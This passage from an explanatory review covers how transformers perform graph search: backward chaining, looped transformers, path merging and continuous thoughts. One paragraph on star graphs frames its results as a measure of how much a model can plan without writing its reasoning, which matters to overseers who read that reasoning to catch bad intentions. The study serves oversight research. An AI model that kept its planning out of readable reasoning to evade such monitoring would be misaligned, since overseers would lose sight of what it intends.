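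The evidence for the climb is good. A linear probe for the edge, applied at each child's position, had an F1 score of 0.11 before layer 1 and 1.00 (no errors) after it. At the parent's position the score reached only 0.19, as expected, because this network attends only to earlier tokens and the child comes after the parent.

Brinkmann and colleagues then used causal scrubbing, which replaces a head's output with its output on another input where the hypothesis says it should mean the same thing. According to the hypothesis, the head in layer ℓ writes the vertex ℓ − 1 edges above the goal. They therefore took the replacement from a different tree with the same vertex at that height. The score is

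(L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random),

where L is the prediction error of the scrubbed network, of random guessing or of the intact network. A score of 1 means that the replacement did no harm. For paths of up to five edges, the network kept close to 100% of its performance.

Unlike an interchange intervention, this swap does not change the variable's value, so the answer should stay the same. The test shows that the answer depends on nothing in the head's output except that value, and it needs no trained alignment map. A head that contributed nothing would also pass, but that is unlikely here because the heads put most of their attention weight on single positions, and in the published examples these positions trace the path up from the goal.

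### Paths longer than five edges

On longer paths, the first four layers still behave as described, but the last two behave differently. Scrubbing those two as if they were deduction heads makes the network give wrong answers with high confidence.

The network partly solves this by climbing from several vertices at once. Some positions in the input, such as the commas, hold nothing the network still uses. The early layers copy other vertices into these positions, which Brinkmann and colleagues call register tokens, and the deduction heads climb from there as well. If a comma holds a path from R down to P, and the last position holds a path from P down to the goal, the network can join these paths and move up several edges in one layer. Other transformers double their reach with every layer.

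A probe recovered the stored paths after layer 4 with an F1 score of about 0.93. Replacing the contents of the register tokens with those from another tree had no effect on paths of up to four edges, almost no effect at five, and a significant effect beyond that. The network evidently uses the stored paths only to find these longer paths. *Deductive Logic in Language Models* (2025) notes that the exact circuit for merging the stored paths remains unexplained.

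The network also has a fallback besides backward chaining. Its last two heads favour children of the current vertex that have children of their own. Each edge in the list lowers its child's score and raises its parent's, except for edges leaving the current vertex, which the heads ignore. This lowers the scores of leaves elsewhere in the tree and roughly cancels out for most other vertices. A child of the current vertex that has children gets only the increase. Choosing such a child is often a good guess on long paths, because the trees branch less along them.

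The match with backward chaining is therefore close for paths of up to five edges and partial for longer ones. The evidence for it also comes from edge lists that start from the leaves, although the network was trained on shuffled lists. Brinkmann and colleagues' preliminary checks suggested that the network uses similar mechanisms for other orders, but with different register tokens.

### A proof that training can find the lookup

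Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent*, proved that training can produce the same lookup in a simpler, one-layer network. The network outputs the goal's parent, adds it to its input, then outputs that node's parent, and so on up to the root.

The trained weights approach a rule with a single strength α. An entry in the input gets attention in proportion to e^α if its child is the current vertex, and in proportion to 1 otherwise. On the maze tree, the input has five edges plus one entry each for the root and the goal, so at the first step the correct edge gets a share of

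e^α / (e^α + 6).

Before training, α is 0 and the share is one seventh. At α = 5 the share is 96%, and it approaches 1 as α grows. Yang and colleagues show that gradient descent keeps increasing α and brings the training error below any ε after a number of updates roughly proportional to 1/ε. The learned rule also works on trees of other shapes and sizes, provided their labels come from the same set.

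The proof assumes that the vectors representing the vertices have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Only the matrix that compares vertices is trained, starting from zero. The training trees are all perfect binary trees of the same depth, which is at least 3, and each update uses the exact average error over all of them. To write the path from root to goal, the network needs a second attention head, which switches it from tracing the path backward to reversing the path once the trace reaches the root.

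Training also supplies the correct vertex at every step, which limits how far the proof applies to Brinkmann and colleagues' network. That network had to pass through several vertices before its first output, and its training data did not specify that it should compute them in that order. The proof does not settle the harder question of whether gradient descent must find a solution that works through the vertices layer by layer.

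### Hops and iterations in looped transformers

Brinkmann and colleagues' network had to learn its lookup separately in each layer. A **looped transformer** applies one block of layers many times, so it could learn the lookup once and repeat it. One might expect each iteration to perform one step of the algorithm.

In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) tested this on permutation traversal. The network receives the shuffled edges of a 16-vertex cycle, a starting vertex and a number of hops, and must output the vertex where the walk ends. Every vertex has one successor, so each step forward is unambiguous, like moving from a node to its parent in a tree.

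Looping did help with learning. A four-layer block repeated eight times learned the task from all five random initialisations. An ordinary 32-layer transformer, with eight times as many parameters, never learned it under the same training, though at a lower learning rate it learned from four of five. Even then, the intermediate vertices mostly became readable at nearly the same point, in its last few layers, whereas in the looped network they became readable gradually.

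How far each iteration advanced depended on how many were available. For walks of eight hops, probes gave the following results:

- With 16 iterations of a two-layer block, two of three seeds advanced about one hop per iteration and finished by iteration 12. The third gave the right answers although hops 2 to 7 never became readable.
- With eight iterations of a four-layer block, all three seeds kept roughly to one hop per iteration. The first hop took about two iterations, and a later iteration made up for it with two hops.
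- With four iterations of an eight-layer block, both seeds packed several hops into single iterations.

To check that the network uses these states, Sesodia and colleagues replaced them with the states from a run that started elsewhere on the same cycle. When they did this after the second iteration, two of three seeds always gave the other run's answer. The third seed always did when they replaced the states after the sixth iteration.

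The results were weaker in a harder version of the test, where the two runs had different cycles. A network that stored only its current vertex should have continued from the copied vertex along the receiving run's cycle. Only one of five seeds did this more often than chance, and it did so at most 19% of the time. The copied states probably contain something besides the current vertex, perhaps about the cycle they came from.

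Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, found that even networks with the same number of loops can advance along a walk at different speeds. They trained networks with a two-layer block on eight-hop walks, supervising only the final answer, and read off a provisional answer after every loop. One trajectory of an eight-loop network advanced mainly one vertex per loop and another mainly two. Six-loop networks advanced at irregular speeds. All of them reached the final answer and kept it when the loops continued.

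Provisional answers can be a poor guide to the computation. In Sesodia and colleagues' networks, provisional answers showed the walk in only one seed per iteration budget, although probes found the intermediate vertices in most seeds. But Wu and colleagues also intervened, by freezing a network that had finished its walk and training a linear map to adjust the hidden state before one extra loop. One map made that loop advance one vertex in 99.6% of cases, compared with 48.2% without it, and another made it advance two vertices in 98.2%. The maps treat each token separately and can't follow an edge by themselves, so the frozen block must have made the hops. However, by its third use in a row, the one-hop map was right only 56.3% of the time.

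Whether a network follows one hop or two seems to depend partly on its attention pattern. Copying the attention pattern from a two-hop run into a one-hop run raised the share of two-hop answers from 0.1% to 65.9%. Wu and colleagues measured this in three networks, which they selected because the networks' provisional answers showed both one-hop and two-hop behavior.

So an iteration isn't a natural unit of the algorithm. The same weights can do different things to different hidden states, and a block with two layers may have room for two lookups. The claim that a looped network walks through the vertices in order still holds for most of the probed seeds, but a causal model of the network should have one variable per hop rather than one per iteration. A researcher then has to locate each hop in each trained network.

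### How many steps language models learn without writing them down

All these networks are small and trained for a single task. Large language models usually write out their reasoning, and researchers who hope to catch bad intentions by reading it want to know how much a model can plan without writing. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measures this with star graphs, in which several equally long branches leave a central source. The model gets the shuffled edges and the end of one branch, and must name that branch's first vertex after the source. All the branches look alike from the source, so with k branches a random guess is right 1/k of the time.

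Each model trained on branches of one length and saw only the final answers. An eight-layer transformer trained from scratch learned branches of three edges but not four, and extending it to 32 layers didn't help. Fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o reached five edges. Xu and colleagues couldn't fine-tune GPT-5.4, but with examples in the prompt and its written reasoning switched off, it scored above chance on branches of up to seven edges. The criterion for success at a given length is lenient, since a model has to beat chance for only one number of branches. At length five, Qwen3-32B succeeded with four or five branches and failed with two, three or ten.

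Models seem to have more trouble discovering the method than carrying it out. Qwen3-32B learned nothing when trained on branches of six edges, but after training on branches of five, it scored above chance on branches of up to eight. When models could write out the steps, they learned to follow branches of 20 edges in 20 training updates.

The range of problems in training probably matters too. Brinkmann and colleagues' trees included both short and long paths, and Sesodia and colleagues started with single hops, so both networks could learn one lookup before they had to chain several. Wu and colleagues' networks may be an exception, since they learned eight hops from final answers alone, but their task was different and they reused one block of weights. The number of steps a network can learn also depends on the training signal. *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (2026)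 reports several times more steps on star graphs when an auxiliary predictor supervises each intermediate step.

The models that succeed seem to trace the branch backward. In the small transformer, attention concentrated on the correct branch when there were three or more branches and the network had learned the task. It spread evenly when the network had not learned the task. The errors of the fine-tuned models are stronger evidence. On branches longer than those it had trained on, 95% of Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers were vertices further along the correct branch. Backward chaining that stopped too early would produce this error, whereas a forward search that stopped too early would not yet have identified the correct branch.

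## Transformers that merge sets of reachable vertices

Brinkmann and colleagues' six-layer network could climb at most five edges when each layer followed one edge. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) describes another six-layer transformer, which chose a correct first step 97% of the time when the goal was 20 edges away. Six layers that each followed one edge would cover six edges, or twelve if the network searched from both ends, so this network must join longer stretches of path.

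Saparov and colleagues call the transformer's method path merging. Each vertex stores a set of vertices reachable from it. In each layer, the vertex adds to its set the set stored by one of the furthest vertices already in it.

### Doubling the reach

Suppose nine vertices form a chain, 0→1→2→…→8, and the goal is to get from 0 to 8. Breadth-first search from the start reaches one new vertex per round, so it needs eight rounds, while path merging needs four. In the first round, each vertex records its own successor. In the second, vertex 0 merges its set with vertex 1's and reaches 2, while vertex 2 merges its set with vertex 3's and reaches 4. In the third, vertex 0 merges its set with vertex 2's and reaches 4, and in the fourth it merges its set with vertex 4's and reaches 8.

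| Round | Breadth-first search: furthest vertex from 0 | Path merging: furthest vertex in the set of 0 | Path merging: furthest vertex in the set of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 8 | | |

The last merge works only because vertex 4 has been extending its own set from the beginning, before vertex 0's set included it. Every vertex has to do this, so for 41 vertices, path merging stores a table of 41², or 1,681, yes-or-no entries, while breadth-first search needs only 41 to mark the vertices it has reached. A transformer has room for this table because each token has its own hidden state, and the transformer can update all the rows in parallel.

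Let A be the matrix with a 1 in row u and column v if an edge leads from u to v or if u = v, and a 0 otherwise. The entry for u and v in Aᵏ is positive exactly when v can be reached from u in at most k edges. Breadth-first search computes only the start's row of A, A², A³ and so on. Repeated squaring computes A, A², A⁴, A⁸ and so on, which requires every row. Path merging is much closer to repeated squaring than to a search from the start. In its pure form, the start and goal don't matter until the end, when the network has to find a child of the start whose set contains the goal.

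Merging differs slightly from squaring, which gives each vertex the combined sets of all the vertices in its old set. A merge adds the set of only one of them. On the maze tree, with every corridor pointing away from S, S holds {S, A, B} after the first round. Squaring turns this into {S, A, B, C, D}, but merging with B gives {S, A, B, D} and leaves out C.

The maze is too small to distinguish path merging from breadth-first search by counting rounds, since both need three rounds to connect S with G. But their memories differ after two rounds, when path merging has already put G in B's set and breadth-first search from S has stored nothing about G.

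### Why a few layers can be enough

With doubling, reaching a goal d edges away takes 1 + ⌈log₂ d⌉ rounds, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Theorists had shown that transformers could use doubling before anyone found a trained network that seemed to. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, proved that a transformer can identify the connected parts of a graph with a number of layers proportional to log D, where D is the greatest distance between two connected vertices. The network's width can grow much more slowly than the size of its input.

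They also argued that narrow transformers can't manage with far fewer layers. Their argument relies on an unproven but widely used conjecture about many computers that each have a small memory and exchange messages in rounds. The conjecture is that these computers need on the order of log N rounds to tell a single cycle of N vertices from two cycles of half the size. Every vertex has two neighbours in both cases, so the difference shows up only over long distances. Sanford and colleagues showed that such computers can simulate a transformer layer in a few rounds, so a narrow transformer that managed with far fewer layers would refute the conjecture. *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (2024) adds that, under the same conjecture, a shallower network would need either a width proportional to the input size or an enormous number of blank extra tokens.

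These proofs show what weights could do, but their constructions can require a lot of resources. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a block of layers repeated ⌈log₂ n⌉ times can decide whether one vertex of an n-vertex graph can reach another, given n³ padding tokens. For 41 vertices, that means six repetitions and 68,921 padding tokens, whereas Saparov and colleagues' network had 128 tokens in total.

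Some evidence suggests that transformers also learn the doubling through training. Sanford and colleagues trained them on strings of letters, where one hop means finding the latest earlier occurrence of the current letter and moving to the letter after it. Four layers handled up to 4 hops, five handled 8, and six handled 16, the largest number of hops tested. The attention patterns also corresponded closely to intermediate positions in the proof's construction. But each position in this task has only one successor, so the task doesn't involve choosing between branches.

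Attention can also do better than doubling. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) proved that each layer of a simplified transformer can triple the reach, so L layers can cover distances of up to 3ᴸ in undirected graphs. If each vertex stores the set of vertices within k edges, attention can match two vertices up to 2k apart because their sets overlap. Copying the other vertex's set then extends the reach to 3k. The researchers also proved that 3ᴸ is the maximum for this architecture with nonnegative weights. Trained versions with two and three layers were reliably accurate only up to distances of 9 and 27, respectively.

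This may explain how the path-merging network can have more layers than it needs, as Saparov and colleagues say it does. With strict doubling, a goal 20 edges away would take six rounds, which would use every layer. But some of the network's merges select tokens by overlapping sets, so it may sometimes reach further than doubling would.

### Training graphs without shortcuts

Saparov and colleagues used directed graphs without cycles. The network receives the start, the goal and a randomly ordered list of edges, and must predict the next vertex on a path to the goal. A problem's difficulty is its **lookahead**, which is the length of the path to the goal or of the longest wrong branch from the start, whichever is shorter. In the maze tree, G is three edges from S, but the lookahead is 2 because a search two edges deep shows that the branch through A ends without reaching G.

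The network has six layers, one attention head per layer and a hidden dimension of 16. Its tokens can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, which is useful when the edges come in no particular order. Its input has room for graphs of up to 41 vertices. Saparov and colleagues trained copies of it on 883 million examples each from different distributions:

- The naive distribution consists of random graphs. Most have a lookahead of 1 or 2, and lookaheads above 6 practically never occur.
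- The star distribution consists of star graphs like those in Xu and colleagues' tests.
- The balanced distribution contains every lookahead from 1 to 20 equally often.

Saparov and colleagues build a balanced graph from a route of the desired length, adding wrong branches from the start vertex that are at least as long as the route. They then add a chain that leads into the start vertex, and more vertices with random connections. Without these additions, the start would be the only vertex with no incoming edge, and a network could exploit such regularities instead of searching.

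The percentages of correct answers on new graphs show how much the training distribution mattered:

| Trained on | Naive graphs | Star graphs | Lookahead 5 | Lookahead 12 | Lookahead 17 | Lookahead 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 99 | 81 | 26 | 40 | 52 | 49 |
| Star | 65 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 98 | 100 |
| Balanced | 99 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 98 | 97 |
| Balanced, lookahead up to 12 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 53 | 49 |

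Only the network trained on the full balanced distribution did well everywhere. The one trained on lookaheads up to 12 scored 99% at lookahead 13, 96% at 14, 84% at 15, 67% at 16 and 53% at 17. A graph of 41 vertices has room for only two branches of 17 edges, so 53% is close to chance.

### Reconstructing the computation

To find out how the networks do this, Saparov and colleagues reconstructed a computation graph for one input at a time, showing which tokens pass information to which others and what that information is. The procedure has five steps:

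1. Run the network and record its activations, attention weights and answer.
2. In the last layer, set each attention weight of the final token to zero, and then separately to the largest value in its row. If either change lowers the score of the network's answer by more than a threshold, mark that attention operation as important. Raising weights is necessary because some heads attend to every token except one, and the low weight is what singles that token out.
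3. Do the same in the earlier layers, marking operations that affect either the answer or the important operations in the last layer.
4. Find out what each important operation depends on. Replace a vertex's label with an unused one, or blank out a position, while keeping the attention patterns of earlier layers fixed. An attention weight depends on how well a vector from the receiving token matches one from the sending token, so changing one vector at a time reveals which token held the relevant label or position.
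5. Chain the operations together, starting from the first layer, where each token holds only its own label and position. An operation is explainable if both tokens already hold everything it depends on, and afterwards the receiving token holds the combined information. Discard operations that don't lead to the answer.

After one layer on the maze tree, the token for B might hold {B, D} and the token for D {D, G}. If the next layer copies from D to B, and step 4 shows that the copying depends on both tokens holding the label D, the operation is explainable. It is also a merge, because it leaves B with {B, D, G}.

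Saparov and colleagues then kept only two kinds of operation, merges and copies from vertices reachable from the start or the goal. They counted an input as explained by path merging if, for every vertex on the route, an unbroken series of merges led from its token in the first layer to the final token in the last layer.

The researchers tested 2,000 inputs, 100 of them naive graphs and 100 for each lookahead from 1 to 19. For the network trained on the full balanced distribution, path merging explained between 92% and 99% of the inputs in each group. For an untrained network, it explained 5% of the naive graphs, 5% of the graphs with lookahead 1, and none of the others. The procedure therefore doesn't find path merging in arbitrary attention patterns. However, it takes a lot of computation, because a network with six layers and 128 tokens has 98,304 attention weights to examine for every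 label and position that the researchers alter.

### Could the test have found a different algorithm?

The first five steps don't assume any particular algorithm, which is an advantage over fitting an alignment map to a chosen candidate, but the classification that follows does assume one. If the network had a second mechanism made of other kinds of operation, the classification would discard those operations, and the percentages wouldn't show it. Saparov and colleagues accept that the network may run other algorithms or heuristics alongside path merging on some inputs.

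The definition of a merge is also broad enough to include operations in which a head looks for a vertex one step beyond the current set, so a network that extended its sets by only one edge per layer could count as merging. The network has too few layers to find long routes this way. For short routes, the better evidence is the share of merges that are maximal, meaning that they join the largest sets available at that layer. In the network trained on all lookaheads, this share was between 69% and 86%, so a substantial minority of its merges joined smaller sets than the ideal algorithm would.

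Saparov and colleagues think this explains why the network trained on lookaheads up to 12 failed beyond 14. In their account, it had more layers than it needed, so training didn't push it to make every merge as large as possible, and it then couldn't search far enough on longer routes. This is plausible, but their figures support it only weakly. At lookahead 17, 80% of that network's merges were maximal and its accuracy was 53%. For the network trained on all lookaheads, the figures were 84% and 98%. A few missed merges in critical places could cause such a gap in accuracy, but an average over all merges can't show whether they did.

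A more serious problem is that path merging "explained" many inputs that the networks got wrong. At lookaheads 17 to 19, the accuracy of the network trained on lookaheads up to 12 was close to chance, yet the test found path merging in 84% to 87% of inputs. At lookahead 5, the network trained on naive graphs was right 26% of the time, but 88% of inputs counted as explained, so at least roughly six in ten inputs must have been both explained and answered wrongly. The test evidently detects that information about the route's vertices reaches the final token, but it doesn't establish that the network has computed which branch they belong to or uses this to choose.

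An untrained network is a weak control here. A network trained or built to run a different search algorithm would be more informative, and so would an interchange intervention on a reachable set. In the chain of nine vertices, an experimenter could replace vertex 4's reachable set after the third round with the set that vertex would have if the edge from 6 to 7 were missing. Path merging would then fail to connect 0 with 8, but breadth-first search from 0 would be unaffected because it doesn't store a set at 4. Saparov and colleagues altered attention weights and input labels, but they didn't swap reachable sets.

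There is good evidence that the successful network combines information about stretches of path, and it must do something like this to be accurate on long routes. The evidence that it uses only path merging is much weaker.

### Larger graphs and larger networks

A network can have enough layers for path merging and still fail to learn it. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks on graphs of different maximum sizes, with 14 random initialisations for each size. As the maximum approached 50 vertices, the share of networks that had learned the task after 236 million examples fell to nearly zero.

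Adding parameters didn't help. Among networks with 0.9 million to 60.4 million parameters, tested on graphs of up to 31 vertices, the larger ones reached an early plateau sooner, but size had no clear relation to the amount of training needed to get past it. A more conventional design, in which tokens attend only to earlier ones, didn't avoid the problem either. Letting the network write out a depth-first search reduced the number of layers it needed, but larger graphs remained harder to learn.

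Saparov and colleagues conclude that future transformers trained in the standard way won't learn to search. That is a bold extrapolation from such small networks, and they acknowledge that much larger models, looped transformers or a curriculum that starts with easier problems might succeed.

Later work attributes part of the problem to how transformers are trained rather than to transformers themselves. Ye and colleagues found that a two-layer transformer trained on random graphs failed on two separate chains of ten vertices, although these were within the theoretical limit of 9 edges. It had learned a shortcut based on how many edges each vertex has. They traced this to training graphs with distances beyond the limit, which reward the shortcut. When they removed those graphs, the network learned the matrix algorithm. Distances beyond the limit can't easily explain the failures on larger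 balanced graphs, since the same limit for eight layers would be 6,561 edges.

*Excessive Supervision and Shortcuts Prevent In-Domain Learning of Trivial Graph Search* (Frydenlund, 2025) reached a similar diagnosis for star graphs, where ordinary language models had done no better than chance. Training rewarded a shortcut, and changing the training made the task solvable. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) proved that a two-layer transformer can learn to write out depth-first search if its first layer is fixed in advance and its training data are suitably symmetric. They tested the learned procedure on graphs of 16 vertices, so their result doesn't show whether larger graphs become harder. They also proved by construction that weights exist for deeper networks whose reach doubles with each added layer, but they didn't train those networks.

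*Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (Roy and Saparov, 2025) is the closest to a follow-up on scale. Roy and Saparov trained each network on examples of which vertices could reach which in one fixed graph, instead of giving it a new graph each time. Larger networks did better on grids but did not improve comparably on graphs made of many separate chains. In a grid where all edges point up or to the right, a network can compare two vertices' coordinates to see whether one can reach the other, without merging any sets. None of these later studies reconstructed the computation of a network trained on the balanced graphs.

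## Search frontiers held in continuous thoughts

A language model that reasons in writing produces one word at a time, so at a fork it has to write down one branch and leave the others for later. Coconut ("chain of continuous thought"), a method by Shibo Hao and colleagues (2024), removes this choice. The model takes its last hidden state, which it would normally use to pick the next word, and feeds it back in as the next input. This vector, called a **continuous thought**, doesn't have to correspond to any one word, so it could stand for many vertices at once. Each thought is also another pass through the same weights, like an extra loop in a looped transformer.

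### A reachable set in one vector

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that a two-layer transformer can search a directed graph in this way. The input lists the edges, two candidate vertices and a start, and the network has to say which candidate the start can reach. Each vertex v has an embedding uᵥ, a vector that represents it. The embeddings have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. In the construction, the thought after c steps is

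t_c = (1/√|V_c|) Σ uᵥ,

where the sum runs over V_c, the set of vertices reachable within c edges, and |V_c| is the size of that set. The inner product of t_c with uᵥ, a measure of their similarity, is 1/√|V_c| if v is in the set and 0 if it isn't, so adding the embeddings together loses none of the members.

The first layer copies the source and target of each edge onto a marker token that follows the edge. In the second layer, the thought attends to the edges whose source it contains and adds their targets to itself. The rest of that layer removes any vertex whose weight is below a small threshold and makes the remaining weights equal.

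On the maze tree, the first thought starts from u_S alone:

1. S matches the edges S→A and S→B. Adding their targets gives t₁ = (u_S + u_A + u_B)/√3, in which each vertex has a weight of 0.58.
2. The new thought matches those two edges again, and also A→C and B→D. A and B now outweigh C and D, because the old thought already contained them. Equalising the weights gives t₂ = (u_S + u_A + u_B + u_C + u_D)/√5, with 0.45 for each vertex.

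A third step adds G. If the candidates are G and an unconnected vertex X, the network then adds both to the thought. G now counts twice and X once, so the network answers G.

This is closer to forward breadth-first search than path merging is, because it stores only vertices reachable from the start. But the thought holds the whole reachable set, not just the frontier, so the network expands old vertices again at every step. The network also couldn't recover the route S-B-D-G from the thought, though the task doesn't require a route.

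The construction needs as many thoughts as the longest distance in the graph. The best known method for a transformer of fixed depth that writes ordinary words needs on the order of n² steps for n vertices, although nobody has proved that fewer steps wouldn't be enough. The construction needs a wide vector, however, because every vertex must have its own direction in it.

### What the trained thoughts contain

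To see whether training finds something similar, Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer network from scratch on ProsQA, logic puzzles in which each sentence, such as "Every dax is a wug", is an edge in a graph. The paths were three or four edges long. At training stage i, the network produced i thoughts and then had to predict the i-th vertex on a correct path. After training, it solved nearly every problem. The same network solved about 75% when it wrote out its steps, and a 12-layer network that wrote out its steps solved 83%. Guessing would give 50%.

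The researchers then calculated the inner product of each thought with each vertex's embedding. These are the mean values, averaged over three training runs:

| Vertices | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not reachable | −0.32 | −0.15 | −0.03 | −0.25 |
| Reachable | 3.64 | 1.45 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| On the frontier | 5.20 | 2.59 | 2.02 | 2.23 |
| On the best path | 6.59 | 4.85 | 5.96 | 9.35 |

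The reachable vertices include the frontier, which here means the vertices exactly i edges from the start. The frontier includes the vertex on the best path.

The thoughts clearly separate reachable vertices from unreachable ones, as the construction requires. But plain breadth-first search weights all frontier vertices equally, whereas by step 4 these thoughts mostly represent the best path. Attention also narrows to that path. At step 1, edges leaving reachable vertices had an average attention score of 2.12, compared with 0.04 for other edges. At step 4, those scores were 0.29 and 0.12, while the score for edges on the best path was 2.23.

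Zhu and colleagues trained another network to predict a random frontier vertex at each stage, and it also favoured the best path, so training on correct paths does not seem to fully explain the preference. The puzzles may contain clues to the correct path. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal*, found that ProsQA's method of building graphs tends to give the correct first vertex fewer incoming and more outgoing edges than the alternatives. A network could use this difference to favour a branch before searching it.

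### How training could produce the mixture

Each training problem shows only one correct path, so it isn't obvious why the other branches stay in the thought at all. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Superposition*, explain this with a single number μ, the **index-matching logit**, which measures how strongly a thought attends to the edges leaving its vertices. In their simplified network, one step gives vertex v the weight

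βᵥ = λᵥ + μ Σ λᵤ,

where λᵥ is its old weight (0 if the search hasn't reached it) and the sum runs over the reached vertices u with an edge to v. If μ is 0, nothing new enters the thought. If μ is positive, every vertex one edge further on gets some weight. If μ is very large, vertices with several incoming edges crowd out the others.

Training changes μ in proportion to d − F(μ), where d is the number of edges from reached vertices into the correct next vertex, and F(μ) is the average of that number over the network's current predictions. As μ grows, F(μ) rises towards the largest number of such edges into any vertex. If d is below this maximum, μ settles at a finite value.

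Suppose the maze tree has an extra edge from A to D, and the correct second vertex is C. After one step the thought contains S, A and B, which together have two edges into D and one into C. The formula for F then gives a balance at μ ≈ 0.89. D gets twice the weight of C, but C stays in the thought. If D were the correct vertex, μ would grow without limit. It would also do so on the original tree, where no vertex has more than one incoming edge, but A and B would still keep equal weights. The bound therefore matters mostly where paths converge.

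The proof assumes that the first layer already copies the edges, the previous thought is already an equal mixture, and attention is linear. It also assumes perpendicular embeddings and training on relabelled copies of a graph, which lets all the vertices share one μ. It explains how one good step leads to the next, but not how the whole network reaches the first one.

Measurements on a full two-layer network fit the theory. Attention logits are the scores from which a network computes its attention weights. The gap in these logits between frontier edges and other edges grew for about 125 passes through the training data and then levelled off. With a training signal that accepted any reachable vertex, the gap kept growing, in line with the theory. Once the network had trained with two thoughts, the gap also appeared at the third and fourth.

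*MUX* (Suleymanzade, Gozeten and colleagues, 2026) specifies the mixture directly instead of leaving it to emerge. Its **multiplexed token** is a continuous thought trained to match a weighted sum of the words in a stretch of written reasoning. If each word has half the weight of the one before, "C D" becomes two thirds C and one third D, and "D C" becomes the reverse, so the order can be recovered. The researchers prove that one such token can carry out a step of breadth-first search, and their models beat strong baselines on two search benchmarks. The target weights encode word order, so a higher weight doesn't mean the model prefers that branch.

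### Do the thoughts affect the answer?

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, fine-tuned GPT-2, a small pretrained language model, on ProsQA and tested whether its answers depend on its continuous thoughts. As a control, they trained a version with fixed placeholder tokens instead of thoughts, so no hidden state was fed back. This version showed the same apparent breadth-first pattern, with probability shifting towards vertices that lead to the goal.

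Removing all the thoughts lowered Coconut's accuracy only from 98.0% to 97.8%. Aswal and colleagues also ran the model on a problem with a different answer and patched in activations from the original problem. Patching the prompt activations largely restored the original output, while patching the thought activations had no effect. On arithmetic problems, however, removing the thoughts cut Coconut's accuracy from 35.7% to 7.7%.

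The result on graphs seems to depend on pretraining. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, fine-tuned four pretrained models, and removing the continuous thoughts lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point in any of them. In the fine-tuned GPT-2, the final answer was already dominant at the first step, which suggests the model had found it while reading the prompt. But removing the thoughts from a two-layer network trained from scratch lowered its accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8%. Since guessing between the two candidates would give 50%, the removal probably disrupted more than the search. Even so, this network evidently relied on its thoughts, which mixed the correct next vertex with alternatives.

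Width mattered more than depth. Among networks trained from scratch with about 15 million parameters, one with two layers of width 768 scored 96.0%, while one with twelve layers of width 320 scored 72.4%. The deeper network lost only 2.4 points without its continuous thoughts. The advantage of width fits the construction, in which each vertex needs its own direction.

Fine-tuned models may use their continuous thoughts at first and then stop. In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026), GPT-2's answers on ProsQA followed substituted thoughts more often early in training. During the middle stages, the model increasingly kept its original answer despite the substitution, even as its accuracy rose. This may be partly due to the training method, since *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) reports that a modified scheme can reduce Coconut's shortcuts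 on ProsQA.

These critiques seriously weaken the claim that fine-tuned Coconut models search in their thoughts. They weaken the same claim about Zhu and colleagues' networks much less, because those networks had no pretraining.

### A search circuit tested by transplants

Cheng and Zhang cite both critiques, and their experiments come closest to answering them. They trained four-layer networks from scratch on graphs with routes of three to six edges, supervising only the final answer. Their "bottleneck-latent" network produces six thoughts and then answers without access to the prompt, so it can't bypass its thoughts as the fine-tuned models did. On routes of seven to twelve edges, it was the most accurate of five variants, slightly ahead of a network that could still see the prompt, while a network trained to write out proofs was the least accurate.

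To find out what the thoughts do, the researchers made pairs of problems that differed only in that two edges, one on the correct route and one on a decoy chain, had their endpoints exchanged. This reversed the answer. They then transplanted a thought from one problem into the other and let the network compute the remaining thoughts. Transplanting an early thought could reverse the answer if the exchanged edges were near the start, but only later thoughts could do so if the edges were deeper in the graph. This is the timing expected from forward search. The pattern was less clear in the network that still had access to the prompt, and absent in one that used placeholder tokens.

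Each transplant replaces a whole thought, however, so it shows that information about deeper edges arrives later, but not that the thought stores this information as a sum of embeddings.

Cheng and Zhang next looked for the parts responsible among the 20 components that turn one thought into the next, 16 attention heads and four feed-forward blocks. They replaced components one at a time with their average outputs, for as long as the network still made at least 90% of its original choices and its scores for the candidates stayed close to the original ones. This left eight components. On new problems with routes of seven to twelve edges, the pruned network agreed with the full one 90.9% of the time. Agreement was 52.7% when they removed those eight components instead, and 55.8% when they kept a random eight. Transplants had nearly the same effect as before, reversing up to 63.9% more answers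 than without a transplant, compared with 69.9% in the full network. They left the processing of the prompt and the final answer unpruned, so the eight components are only the recurrent part of the search.

One attention head in the last layer looks up edges much as the head in the proof does. Changing an edge's source affected the answer mainly through the head's keys, which determine where it attends, and changing the target did so mainly through its values, which determine what it copies. A feed-forward block then helps write the result into the next thought.

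The search can run faster than one edge per thought, since six thoughts are enough for many routes of up to twelve edges. Using five or seven thoughts hardly changed the accuracy. Cheng and Zhang attribute the speed to a second process running alongside the first. While the network reads the prompt, the positions of the two candidates pick up information about the graph around them. The lookup head and two others then compare each thought with this information, so evidence for a candidate can build up in the thought before the search has followed every edge to that candidate.

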